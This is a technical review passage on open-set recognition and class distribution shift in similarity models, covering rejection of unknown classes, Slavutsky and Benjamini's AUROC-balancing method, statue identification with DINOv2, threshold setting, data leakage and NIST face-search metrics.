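Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class mean, relative to the spread of the training data in each direction. It accepts none of the unrelated images but nearly half of the unlisted plankton, so a developer who tested it only on unrelated images would miss these errors. ViM, which combines the raw class scores with the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of the known data, did best overall in this comparison.

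Near classes are not harder for every method. The energy and softmax scores accepted more of the unrelated images than of the unlisted plankton, an example of open space risk. Han and colleagues used the test results to choose the best network for each method, separately for near and far classes, so the figures are somewhat optimistic and a row may combine results from two networks.

Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, withheld different classes of Baltic plankton in each of five rounds. Before thresholds were applied, their methods named 97% to 99% of known images correctly. With thresholds, the methods rejected on average only 59% to 80% of unknown images. On the zooplankton (animal plankton) set, the rejection rate had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 percentage points between rounds, so a test with a single choice of withheld classes could be very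 misleading. Total accuracy obscured most of these problems because known images outnumbered unknown ones. The best method on that set was right on 94% of all images but failed to reject a quarter of the unknown ones.

Skin images remain difficult too. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its full method accepted 74% of unknown images on one skin dataset (AUROC 0.733) and 56% on another (AUROC 0.857).

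### When the embedding keeps the difference but the score misses it

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, attribute overconfidence to unknown classes that overlap with known ones in the embedding. They tested their method on network traffic from industrial control systems, not images. The method adds random noise to a trained network's weights and measures how much its outputs change. This score alone was 99.7% accurate on one dataset but only 72% and 73% accurate on two others. Adding two classifiers, trained on known examples and on inputs the system had already flagged as unknown, raised the two lower figures to 99.96% and 95.3%. The gain depends on a batch of incoming data that includes some easily recognised unknowns, which a single photograph sent to an app does not provide.

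Embeddings can contain the information needed for rejection even when a distance rule can't use it. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied networks trained to classify skin lesions while hiding whether an image came from an ISIC set or from PAD-UFES-20. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.40 at separating the two sources, worse than guessing, because the PAD-UFES-20 images lay closer to the known class means than the ISIC test images did. A classifier trained on the same embeddings with source labels reached 0.72 to 0.81. The study tested a change in image source rather than a new class, and the training had deliberately hidden the source. The classifier also needed labelled images from both sources, and a developer has none for an unknown class.

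## Matching pairs when new classes come from a different population

The skin lesion networks missed new lesion types partly because training had discarded the features that set those types apart. The features a network discards depend on the classes it trains on. If most of those classes are of one kind, the network may keep the features that separate classes of that kind and lose those that separate other classes.

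Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, study this problem for systems that decide whether two inputs show the same person or object. "Zero-shot" here means that every class is new when the system is in use. In their example, 80% of the people in the training data are blond, but only 10% of the people in later use are. Nobody recorded hair colour, so the developers don't know that the two populations differ. In this kind of class distribution shift, the mix of people changes, but the way any one person looks in photographs does not. The shift happens once, between training and use, unlike the gradual changes in a data stream.

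The shift matters because the network learns to tell people apart by comparing pairs of different people. If 80% of the people in training are blond, about 64% of random pairs consist of two blond people and 4% of two people with other hair colours. In use, where 10% of people are blond, these shares are 1% and 81%. The most common comparison in use was therefore rare in training. If the network is bad at it, a face search will give strangers the names of people in the gallery.

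When developers know which attribute will shift, they can collect balanced data or give more weight to the rare group, but they can do neither if the attribute isn't recorded.

### A model with two types of class

Slavutsky and Benjamini analyse a simplified version of the problem in which each image is a list of features. Each class has a centre, and an image of that class is the centre plus random noise with variance ν_z in every feature. There are two types of class, a majority and a minority, and three groups of features:

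- d₀ shared features, in which the class centres of both types vary moderately (variance ν₀)
- d₁ majority features, in which the centres of majority classes vary a lot (ν⁺) and those of minority classes very little (ν⁻)
- d₂ minority features, in which it is the other way round

For example, the species of one butterfly family might differ mainly in wing spots, those of another mainly in wing shape, and both somewhat in size. A feature helps tell classes apart if the class centres vary at least as much as the noise, so the model assumes ν⁻ < ν_z ≤ ν₀ < ν⁺.

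The network multiplies each feature by a weight wⱼ, and the distance between images x and y is

D = Σ wⱼ² (xⱼ − yⱼ)²

Training minimises a version of the contrastive loss, which favours small distances between matching pairs and large distances between non-matching pairs. For a pair at distance D, the loss is D² if the pair matches and (m − D)² if it doesn't, where m is the margin. Unlike the usual contrastive loss, this version also penalises non-matching pairs that are farther apart than the margin, which simplifies the algebra.

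### Why training favours the majority

Raising a feature's weight moves non-matching pairs apart, but it also moves matching pairs apart, because two images of the same class differ by noise. The higher weight is worthwhile only if the feature separates the non-matching pairs that are common in training. If 90% of the classes are majority classes, 81% of non-matching pairs come from two majority classes, 18% are mixed, and only 1% come from two minority classes.

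In Slavutsky and Benjamini's simulations, the noise variance and ν₀ are both 1, ν⁺ is 2 and ν⁻ is 0.1. With these values, the squared difference between two images in one feature averages 2 if they show the same class, and more if they show different classes. The last column of the table gives the squared weights that minimise the expected loss when 90% of classes are of the majority type and the margin is 1.

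| Features | Same class | Two majority classes | Two minority classes | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 shared | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.0086 |
| 10 majority | 2 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.0095 |
| 10 minority | 2 | 2.2 | 6 | 0.0020 |

A minority feature adds 2.2 to the squared difference between examples from two majority classes, hardly more than the 2 it adds for a matching pair. Its squared weight is therefore less than a quarter of a majority feature's.

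With these weights, the distance summed over all 25 features averages 0.32 between images of the same class, 0.79 between images of two majority classes and 0.50 between images of two minority classes. With equal weights, images of different classes would be about twice as far apart as images of the same class, for both majority and minority classes. Training raises this ratio to about 2.5 for the majority and lowers it to 1.6 for the minority. If a developer tests the system on majority classes and sets the cutoff for a match at 0.55, about halfway between 0.32 and 0.79, the system would wrongly match images of two minority classes at their average distance of 0.50.

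Proposition 1 in the paper gives conditions under which this must happen. Let ρ be the share of majority classes in training. If ρ is more than half and

h_l < (d₂ + 2) / (d₁ + 2) < h_u

then the weights that minimise the loss put at least as much total squared weight on the majority features as on the minority features. The bounds h_l and h_u depend on ρ and the four variances. For the values above they are 1.87 and 2.20, so with 10 majority features the proposition covers only cases with 21 to 24 minority features. It doesn't cover the two equal groups in the table.

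Slavutsky and Benjamini note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they give an exact solution for other cases. The proof wrongly drops the factors d₁ and d₂ between two lines, and the exact solution wrongly doubles one term, so the bounds may be wrong. The weights in the table do not depend on these bounds because they come from minimising the loss directly.

The number of features suited to each type of class also matters. According to Slavutsky and Benjamini, when the two groups of features are equal in size, training favours the features suited to the majority type whenever ρ is above 0.5. With 10 features suited to one type and 5 to the other, training favours the group of 10 at every value of ρ. Classes of the minority type can therefore be well separated if enough features suit them.

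Real networks have many layers, and their features don't fall into such neat groups, but similar effects occur in them. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) describes feature suppression, in which a network uses only some of the features that would help. Its experiments show that changing the pairs used in training changes which features the network learns.

### Drawing small subsets of classes

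The remedy relies on small samples varying more than large ones. A large random sample of the training classes has about the same mix of types as the whole set, but a sample of two or three classes can have a very different mix. Some of these small samples will consist mostly of minority classes, even though nobody knows which classes those are.

Slavutsky and Benjamini illustrate this with six classes, A to F, of which D and F belong to the minority type. Of the 20 possible subsets of three classes, four contain both D and F, so minority classes make up two thirds of each, compared with one third of the full set. Another 12 contain one minority class, and four contain none.

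For each class in a subset, the method then draws equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. The second image of each non-matching pair comes from another class in the same subset. D with F is one of 15 possible pairs of different classes in the full set, but one of three in the subset A, D, F.

Sampling in this way is not enough by itself. D with F occurs in 4 of the 20 subsets, and each subset has three pairs of classes, so it accounts for 4 of 60 pairs, which is again 1 in 15. A network that minimises the average loss over all subsets therefore has the same reason as before to neglect the minority features. The method adds a penalty for uneven performance:

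total loss = average loss over the subsets + λ × variance of the AUROC across subsets

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network separates A from B well but confuses D with F, the AUROC varies between subsets. Training can then reduce the penalty by giving more weight to features that separate D from F.

There must be enough subsets to include pairs of minority classes. If a tenth of the classes are of the minority type, two classes drawn at random are both of that type about 1% of the time. Slavutsky and Benjamini used 68 subsets of two classes per training step in their simulations, which gives about an even chance that at least one subset contains two minority classes. A 95% chance would take about 300 subsets. With 68, such pairs still turn up regularly because training runs for many steps.

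### Balancing AUROC instead of the loss

Earlier methods for making performance even across sets of training data often balance the loss. VarREx, for example, penalises the variance of the loss across those sets. Slavutsky and Benjamini argue that this is a poor fit for similarity models, because the network soon ranks most non-matching pairs correctly. The distances of those pairs, and therefore the loss, can still differ a lot.

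The table below shows four invented subsets, each with one matching and one non-matching pair. The loss is the ordinary contrastive one with a margin of 0.5, and AUROC is 1 if the matching pair is closer than the non-matching pair.

| Subset | Distance of matching pair | Distance of non-matching pair | Loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 |
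| 3 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

Subsets 1 and 2 differ fivefold in loss, although the network ranks the pairs correctly in both. Subsets 3 and 4 have the same loss, but only subset 4 has an error. A penalty on the variance of the loss would therefore penalize the difference in loss between subsets 1 and 2, but not the difference in errors between subsets 3 and 4.

AUROC counts how often a matching pair is closer together than a non-matching pair. This count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. The method therefore replaces each 0 or 1 in the count with 1 / (1 + e^(−βt)), where t is how much farther apart the non-matching pair is than the matching one. With β = 10, a comparison counts as 0.88 when t = 0.2 and as 0.12 when t = −0.2.

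Equal AUROCs across subsets do not guarantee that one threshold works for all of them. As with the triplet loss, the network can rank the pairs correctly within each subset and still place a matching pair in one subset farther apart than a non-matching pair in another. This problem is familiar in face recognition. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which a single threshold gave different error rates for different demographic groups. Slavutsky and Benjamini report only AUROC, so their results don't show how often a system with a fixed threshold would make false matches after a shift.

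### Simulations

The simulations use the model above with extra features that contain only noise. The network turns each input into 16 numbers. Slavutsky and Benjamini trained it with different shares of minority classes, then tested it on new classes with either the training mix or a shift towards the minority type. For example, when the minority type made up 10% of the training classes, it made up 90% of the shifted test classes. The table shows the average AUROC over ten runs.

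| Minority share in training | Ordinary training, same mix | Ordinary training, shifted | Subsets without penalty, shifted | Loss balanced, shifted | AUROC balanced, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.729 | 0.767 |
| 10% | 0.948 | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| 30% | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.880 | 0.881 |

The shift lowered AUROC under ordinary training by 22 points in the first row and 14 in the second. Balancing AUROC recovered 3 to 4 points in each, about a fifth of the drop. Drawing subsets without the penalty made no real difference, as expected from the arithmetic for the six classes, and balancing the loss did no better. When 30% of the training classes were of the minority type, ordinary training did nearly as well after the shift as before it, so there was little to gain. The accompanying text gives slightly different figures for that case, but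 its best reported gain is also under one point.

The method barely lowered AUROC when the mix stayed the same (0.947 against 0.948 in the second row). Ordinary training put most of its weight on the majority features. Balancing AUROC moved weight to the shared and minority features, as the model predicts. The gain over ordinary training remained significant with smaller embeddings, other variances and unequal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs.

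These tests use data generated from the very model that motivated the method, so they show that it works when the assumptions hold.

### Butterflies and celebrities

Slavutsky and Benjamini also ran two experiments on real photographs. One used two butterfly families, Lycaenidae (blues, coppers and hairstreaks) and Nymphalidae (brush-footed butterflies), from ETHEC, a collection of 47,978 images covering 561 species. Nymphalidae made up 10% of the species in training and 90% in the test. The other experiment used CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. The share of blond people rose from 5% in training to 95% in the test, a shift in the opposite direction from their introductory example.

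| Data | Training | AUROC, same mix | AUROC, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ordinary | 0.826 | 0.666 |
| CelebA | AUROC balanced | 0.836 | 0.697 |
| ETHEC | ordinary | 0.869 | 0.786 |
| ETHEC | AUROC balanced | 0.872 | 0.838 |

The method recovered about 5 of the 8 points lost on butterflies but only 3 of the 16 lost on faces. An AUROC of 0.697 means that in about 30% of comparisons, two photographs of different people are closer together than two of the same person. Both networks were small, and current face recognition systems are far more accurate.

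On butterflies, the standard deviation between runs was 0.049, about as large as the gain. Slavutsky and Benjamini compared the methods run by run on identical data splits and found the improvement significant on both datasets (adjusted p-values of 0.006 for faces and 0.04 for butterflies). Balancing the loss also helped, but less, with a shifted AUROC of 0.676 on faces and 0.805 on butterflies.

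In both experiments, the gain came mainly from pairs of different minority classes, where the problem lies according to the model. Ordinary training did better on matching pairs.

Developers who don't know which attribute will shift can't use it to choose settings such as λ either. Slavutsky and Benjamini chose their settings without the real attributes by making one up. They found the direction in which the training data vary most, labelled the top 10% of examples along it as one group, and chose the settings that performed best when that group's share changed.

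Both experiments concern a single attribute with two values, and Slavutsky and Benjamini leave correlated attributes to later work. The method also requires some minority classes in training, because otherwise no subset can contain two of them.

### Groups left out of training

Part of the drop in these experiments might have nothing to do with training, because blond celebrities may be harder to tell apart than others. Even a network trained on a balanced population would then do worse on them. Comparing networks with different training populations on the same test pairs avoids this problem.

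Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, tested face matching on groups left out of training. They trained one network on about 28,000 people divided equally among four groups, which the dataset labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, and four more networks with a different group left out of each. They then tested every network on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group, half of them showing the same person. Both photographs in a pair came from the same group.

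| Group | Accuracy, all groups in training | Accuracy, this group left out |
|---|---|---|
| African | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Asian | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| Caucasian | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Indian | 94.0% | 90.2% |

Leaving out a group also reduced the training data by a quarter, but accuracy on the other three groups fell by less than one percentage point each time. Nearly all of the drop for the missing group therefore comes from its absence. For African faces, the error rate rose from 7% to 20%. This shift is stronger than the ones Slavutsky and Benjamini studied because the missing group was absent from the training data, and their method could not have corrected it.

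The network trained without Caucasian faces had more even accuracy across the four groups than the one trained on everyone, because its accuracy on Caucasian faces had fallen close to its accuracy on the others. A penalty on uneven AUROC could in principle also even out performance by making the best group worse, although the ordinary training loss works against this. Slavutsky and Benjamini found no drop in accuracy on the original mix.

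### Related methods and larger shifts

Other methods also look for weak groups without using group labels in training. *ProME* (2026), which addresses ordinary classification, builds training sets with different mixes of examples by comparing each example's distance to its own class's average embedding with its distances to those of other classes. However, it uses validation data with group labels to adjust the classifier and choose settings. Slavutsky and Benjamini's method does not need such validation data.

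Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026) have since tried to separate shared from specific features more directly in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They train a network to produce two embeddings of each input. One should contain only what is common to all conditions, such as different hospitals or treatments, and the other what is specific to one condition. A classifier is trained to predict the condition from a reconstruction of the input made from the shared embedding alone, and the network learns to prevent this. Every training example must be labelled with its condition, so the method does not solve the problem of an unrecorded attribute. They tested how well it separates factors in synthetic data, images and measurements of gene activity in single cells, but did not test it on matching new classes.

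The shift can occur even when all the classes are of one type. *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (Milbich, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) measured how far the test classes lie from the training classes by comparing the mean and spread of the two sets' embeddings in a separate, pretrained network. It then swapped classes between the sets to increase that distance.

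The usual division of the 196 car models, half for training and half for testing, was an easy one. The distance between its training and test photographs was 8.6, compared with 2.3 when both sets show the same models and over 200 for some of the harder divisions. Many published results on new classes, including those for car models in the tests of crowding, therefore come from the easy end of the range.

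In tests on images of birds, cars and products, the share of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class fell steadily as the distance between training and test classes grew. This happened with every training method tested. Larger networks started with a higher share than smaller ones but lost about as much. The ranking of the methods was fairly stable for birds and cars, but two methods did unexpectedly badly on the harder train/test splits of the product images.

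Milbich and colleagues found that retraining the last layer of each network on two or five photographs of each new bird species helped, and that it helped more when the test classes were further from the training classes. A system with a gallery may already have such photographs from enrolment. However, retraining changes every embedding, so the developer would also have to recompute the gallery and set a new threshold.

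## Identifying statues and rejecting those not in the collection

A developer can avoid retraining by using a general-purpose network without training it on the classes it must identify. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, tested this on the bronze dwarves of Wrocław, Poland. The city has several hundred of these small statues, and a phone guide for tourists would have to work out which one a visitor has photographed.

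The test set, Doppeldwarf-306, has 1,691 photographs of 306 dwarves from Wikimedia Commons. Each statue or fixed group of statues is its own class. Some look almost the same because their makers designed them as a series. The typical statue has only four photographs.

### Nearest-neighbour search without training

Kargın compared thirteen networks, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled photographs to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image, and DINOv3 is its successor. CLIP learned to match images with their captions.

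The system compares the query's embedding with that of every photograph in the gallery. A statue's similarity score is the highest cosine similarity between the query and any photograph of that statue, and the system names the statue with the highest score. Kargın used each photograph in turn as the query and the other 1,690 as the gallery. Top-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the right statue came first, was 93.1% with DINOv2, 94.4% with DINOv3 and 82.9% with CLIP. The best of the thirteen networks reached 94.7%.

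Storing a separate embedding for each photograph helped. When Kargın averaged each statue's embeddings into one vector, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 85.1%. The cattle and vein systems do average their embeddings, but their images show a muzzle or finger from much the same angle, whereas people photograph statues from all sides.

The statues most often confused with each other were lookalikes, but only 14% of DINOv2's 116 errors were mix-ups within a family of similar statues. In some of the photographs behind the other errors, the dwarf takes up a few dozen pixels of a building's facade.

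A phone's approximate location can also help identify a statue. Kargın added a bonus to each statue's score that shrinks with distance from the user. In a simulation with the user 25 metres from the statue, this raised DINOv2's accuracy from 93.4% to 98.7% on the 294 statues with known positions. The bonus might make rejection harder, though, because enrolled statues nearby still get it when the photographed statue isn't in the gallery.

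### Making a known statue unknown

To test rejection, Kargın removed all photographs of the query's statue from the gallery, leaving no correct match. Doing this for every photograph gave 1,691 unknown queries alongside the 1,691 known ones. The same photographs serve as both known and unknown queries, so differences in blur or source can't make the unknown ones easier to spot.

A few unknown statues remain in the gallery under another name. The musician *Grajek*, for example, has its own class but is also part of a group that forms a separate class. These overlaps involve 36 photographs, too few to change the results much.

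The system sets the threshold for each query using only the other 305 statues. For a photograph of a baker statue, it takes the scores of all known queries that show other statues and sets the threshold at the score that 90% of them reach. The system therefore accepts about 90% of known queries, and the share of unknown queries it accepts depends on how well the scores separate the two groups.

| Network | AUROC, similarity score | Unknown accepted | AUROC, margin | Unknown accepted |
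|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.896 | 38.3% | 0.927 | 19.6% |
| DINOv3 | 0.926 | 21.6% | 0.959 | 7.7% |
| CLIP | 0.806 | 67.4% | 0.852 | 59.1% |

The margin in the last two columns is the best-matching statue's score minus the second-best's. Using it instead of the similarity score halved DINOv2's false acceptances and cut DINOv3's by almost two thirds, but helped CLIP much less.

### One query under both rules

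Suppose a visitor photographs the baker, and the gallery has three photographs each of the baker, a miller and a fireman. The query's similarity scores (all invented) are 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70 for the baker, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.50 for the miller, and 0.57, 0.52 and 0.45 for the fireman. To accept a match, one rule requires a similarity score of at least 0.60, and the other requires a margin of at least 0.08.

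| | Baker in the gallery | Baker removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best statue | baker, 0.78 | miller, 0.62 |
| Second-best statue | miller, 0.62 | fireman, 0.57 |
| Margin | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Fifth-nearest photograph | miller, 0.58 | miller, 0.50 |

Both rules accept the query when the baker is in the gallery. When it is not, the similarity rule wrongly matches the query to the miller, because their similarity of 0.62 is above the 0.60 threshold. The margin rule rejects the query, because the margin of 0.05 is below the minimum of 0.08. An unknown dwarf usually resembles several enrolled dwarves about equally, since all are small bronze figures on a pavement, so its margin is usually small.

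The margin also stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount. If dusk lowers every score by 0.20, the baker's best score drops to 0.58 and the similarity rule rejects him, but his margin is still 0.16.

Kargın also tried the similarity of the fifth-nearest photograph as the score. With DINOv2, its AUROC was only 0.637, and a threshold that accepted 90% of known statues also accepted 82% of unknown ones. Each statue has about four photographs, and one is the query, so the gallery has only about three of the correct statue. The fifth-nearest photograph therefore usually shows a different statue, whether or not the correct one is enrolled. In the example, both 0.58 and 0.50 measure how much the baker looks like the miller.

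Pilarek and colleagues found the same problem in vein recognition, where the gallery has one averaged vector per finger. Averaging the five highest scores instead of using only the highest lowered AUROC from 0.996 to 0.799, because at least four of the five scores come from the wrong fingers. The best match was still correct for 99.4% of known queries.

The other photographs of the best-matching class can still be useful. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) shows that, in face search, the ranks of the best-matching person's other photographs help show whether the person in the query is enrolled. In the example, the baker's other two photographs rank second and third when he is enrolled, but when he is missing, the miller is the best match and the miller's other two rank second and fifth.

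### Where the margin fails

The margin rule tends to reject a known statue whose lookalike is also enrolled. Kargın shows a query from one of three near-identical groups of pillar dwarves. The correct group scores highest, but its score differs from the next group's only in the third decimal place, so any useful margin threshold would reject the match.

The margin also doesn't reflect how high the scores are, a weakness it shares with softmax probabilities. If a photograph of a shoe scored 0.21 against one dwarf and 0.09 against the next, its margin of 0.12 would pass. All of Kargın's unknown queries show dwarves, so the test doesn't measure this risk. *The Met Dataset*, a benchmark for recognising museum exhibits, also includes queries unrelated to the museum.

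The evidence test by Chen and colleagues should catch the shoe. It combines several checks, one of which measures whether the query lies within the usual distance of the predicted class's training images. The weakest check sets the strength of the evidence for that class, so a clear lead over the rivals can't make up for being far from the class. Enrolled lookalikes remain a problem, though. Another check compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest rival class, much as the margin does, so it can also count against a known input that has a close lookalike.

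### How a high AUROC goes with many false acceptances

With DINOv2, the similarity rule accepts 38.3% of unknown statues despite an AUROC of 0.896. AUROC averages over all known queries, including easy ones, but the threshold must be low enough to accept some of the hardest.

Suppose there are ten known queries. Eight score higher than 97% of the unknown queries, the ninth higher than 62%, and the tenth higher than 58%. The AUROC is the average of these shares, (8 × 0.97 + 0.62 + 0.58) / 10 = 0.896. To accept nine of the ten known queries, the threshold has to be as low as the ninth query's score, so the system also accepts 38% of the unknown queries. If each known query instead scored higher than 89.6% of the unknown queries, the AUROC would be the same, but the system would accept only about 10% of the unknown queries.

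Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) report a similar case in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of house numbers and got an AUROC of 0.899. At a threshold that kept 95% of the known images, the system accepted 51% of the house numbers but only 4% of images from Tiny ImageNet. They object to the common practice of choosing a separate threshold for each set of unknown images, because a system in use has only one threshold for all images.

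They also note that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that some threshold separates the two groups. If all known inputs score 0.52 and all unknown ones 0.50, the AUROC is 1, but a slight change in the scores could undo the separation. Their alternative, AUTC, is the average of the areas under the two error-rate curves, plotted against the threshold from 0 to 1, so lower is better. AUTC is 0.49 for these scores and 0.10 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. However, stretching the scale of the scores changes AUTC without altering any decision.

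Kargın counts known queries as accepted even when the system gives them the wrong name. DINOv2 misnames 6.9% of known queries before any rejection, so at 90% acceptance it correctly names between 83% and 90% of all known queries. *SmoothOperator* (2026) instead reports the share of known inputs that a system names correctly when it accepts 5% of unknown ones. Van den Bergh and colleagues choose a threshold on validation data, then measure how many known inputs the system names correctly and how many unknown ones it rejects at that threshold.

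The number of wrong names also depends on how often visitors photograph statues outside the gallery. Kargın found usable Commons categories for 469 dwarves, but 163 had too few suitable photographs to include. If visitors photographed all 469 equally often, about 350 of every 1,000 queries would show a dwarf outside the gallery. DINOv2 would give wrong names to about 130 of these under the similarity rule and about 70 under the margin rule. DINOv3 would give wrong names to about 27 under the margin rule. The real numbers would probably be lower, since the missing dwarves tend to be the ones people photograph least.

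### Thresholds from held-out classes

Kargın's threshold uses only known queries, so it can't aim for a particular false acceptance rate. The cattle system did this by using animals left out of its gallery. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) treats about half of the training classes as known and the rest as unknown, then picks the settings that balance performance with and without the unknown classes.

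Pilarek and colleagues apply the same idea to vein recognition, with a threshold on the similarity score of the best match. They leave some people out of the gallery and try a range of thresholds on validation images of known and left-out people. They suggest choosing the threshold that gives the highest AUROC or open-set classification rate, or one that keeps false acceptances below a set limit. Only the limit can be used to choose a threshold, because AUROC and the area under the open-set classification curve are the same at every threshold.

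A well-chosen threshold can't make up for poor embeddings. On one finger-vein dataset, Pilarek and colleagues' system had an AUROC of 0.997 and an equal error rate of 1.6%. On another, which has only 1,440 images, the best match was right for 91.5% of known queries, but the AUROC was 0.790 and the equal error rate was 31.5%. They attribute the weaker results to the small amount of training data.

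A threshold can also stop working when photo quality changes. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* describes a face system with a threshold of 0.495, set on clear police photographs. When the query images were reduced to 14 × 14 pixels and enlarged again, the best threshold fell to between 0.30 and 0.33, and the original threshold accepted fewer than 2% of enrolled people.

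The study's alternative runs ten separately trained copies of a network and accepts a name only if all ten agree, so it needs no threshold. On the worst images, this method accepted 28% to 46% of enrolled people and rejected at least 97% of people who were not enrolled. When it accepted an enrolled person, the name was right at least 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for a threshold re-tuned to those images. On clear images the threshold was better, since the ten copies agreed on a wrong name for 6% to 8% of people who were not enrolled. These galleries had at most 13,000 people, while some face searches use databases of millions.

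### Photographs by the same person

Two photographers took 67% of the pictures in Doppeldwarf-306. Photographers often take several shots of a dwarf in a row, so a query's nearest neighbour may be almost the same picture. This leakage between the gallery and the queries makes a test easier than real use, where a tourist's photographs are not in the gallery.

Kargın therefore removed from the gallery every photograph by the query's own photographer. This left 534 queries with no photograph of the right statue, so the comparison covers the other 1,157. DINOv2's accuracy on them fell from 94.2% to 81.8%. Having fewer examples of the right statue also lowers accuracy, whoever took the photographs. To separate the two effects, Kargın instead removed the same number of photographs at random, and accuracy fell to 84.5%. So most of the drop came from having fewer examples, and 2.6 points came from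 losing the photographer's own pictures.

| Network | Accuracy, photographer withheld | Points lost to the photographer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 2.6 |
| DINO | 74.4% | 6.9 |
| CLIP | 54.1% | 13.2 |

DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored only about one point below DINOv2 in the ordinary test on all queries (92.0% against 93.1%), but seven points below it in this one. Leakage can therefore hide differences between networks as well as inflate their scores. For DINOv3, the margin of error includes zero, so the network may not depend on the photographer.

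Counting matching points between two photographs gives more direct evidence of near-duplicates. When the gallery included other pictures by the same photographer, the median count was 58 for the right statue and 4 for wrong ones. Without those pictures, the medians were 6 and 4.

Leakage also makes rejection look easier, since it raises the scores of known queries. With the photographer withheld, the AUROC of DINOv2's similarity score fell from 0.896 to 0.798, though some of this drop must come from having fewer examples. A threshold set with the photographer's pictures in the gallery would probably be too high for tourists' photos and reject more than 10% of known statues. Lowering it would cause more unknown statues to be accepted.

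Other researchers have found the same problem. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017) reports that even comparing raw pixels works in one widely used split of a photo collection, because shots from the same moment appear on both sides. Its harder splits separate photographs by album or date. *WildlifeReID-10k* (2024), a collection for recognising individual animals, keeps similar photographs together when dividing the data and reserves about 5% of the animals as unknown. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) groups pictures from automatic wildlife cameras similarly, but 16% to 18% of the images outside the training set still share a camera's view with a training image, though they show a different animal or moment.

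### Estimating the risk of each decision

A threshold doesn't show how likely a decision is to be wrong. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, keep the threshold rule and score the risk of each decision, so that a person can check the riskiest ones. Their method, MPRisk, estimates the probability that the query belongs to each class in the gallery and the probability that it belongs to none. It assumes that half of all queries are unknown.

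The risk depends on what the system decided. The invented cases below use a gallery of two statues.

| Decision | Baker | Miller | Unknown | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as baker | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30, mostly a wrong name |
| Accepted as baker | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30, mostly a false acceptance |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40, a false rejection |

A very blurry photograph of the baker may lie far from everything in the gallery, so the model treats it as almost certainly unknown. MPRisk therefore adds a penalty to rejections when the embedding network's estimate of image quality is low. Four weights, tuned on validation data, set the importance of the three errors and this penalty.

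Erlygin and colleagues measured how well each score identifies wrong decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. On a face benchmark, at a threshold that accepts 10% of unknown people, MPRisk scored 0.83, and a score based on the margin between the two most likely answers got 0.75. With equal weights, MPRisk scored 0.44, so its performance depends heavily on tuning them. On four benchmarks covering faces, whales and dolphins, and voices, MPRisk was best or tied for best at all 12 thresholds tested.

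MPRisk did worse on questions from Yahoo Answers, scoring 0.66 against 0.77 for HolUE, an earlier method. Nearly all the errors there were false rejections, so the tuning favoured detecting those, and MPRisk's AUROC for detecting false acceptances was only 0.20, far worse than guessing. Erlygin and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to how serious each type of error is in practice. They did not test whether the weights still work after the gallery changes, which happens with every enrolment.

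Kargın similarly used the margin to decide which queries to check with a slower method. A network called LoFTR compares the query point by point with photographs of the ten best-matching statues. With the photographer withheld, checking every query this way raised DINOv2's accuracy from 81.8% to 85.5%. Checking only the 30% of queries with the smallest margins raised it to 85.3% and took less than a third of the computing time.

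## Face searches in databases of millions

Kargın's gallery held 306 statues, while a police or visa database can hold millions of people. Each person in the database adds a chance that a photograph of someone who isn't in it will falsely match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run open-set tests of face search since 2002.

### How NIST tests a search

Companies send NIST their software as compiled files, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports results for 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university. The largest gallery holds mugshots of 12 million people. NIST searched it with 154,549 photographs of people in the gallery and 331,254 of people kept out of it.

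The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not enrolled that return anybody. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person. Both depend on the number of people enrolled, N, and the threshold, T. The second also depends on R, the number of candidates that somebody examines:

- FPIR(N, T) = searches for unenrolled people that return anyone scoring at least T / all searches for unenrolled people
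- FNIR(N, R, T) = searches for enrolled people in which the right person is not among the top R or scores below T / all searches for enrolled people

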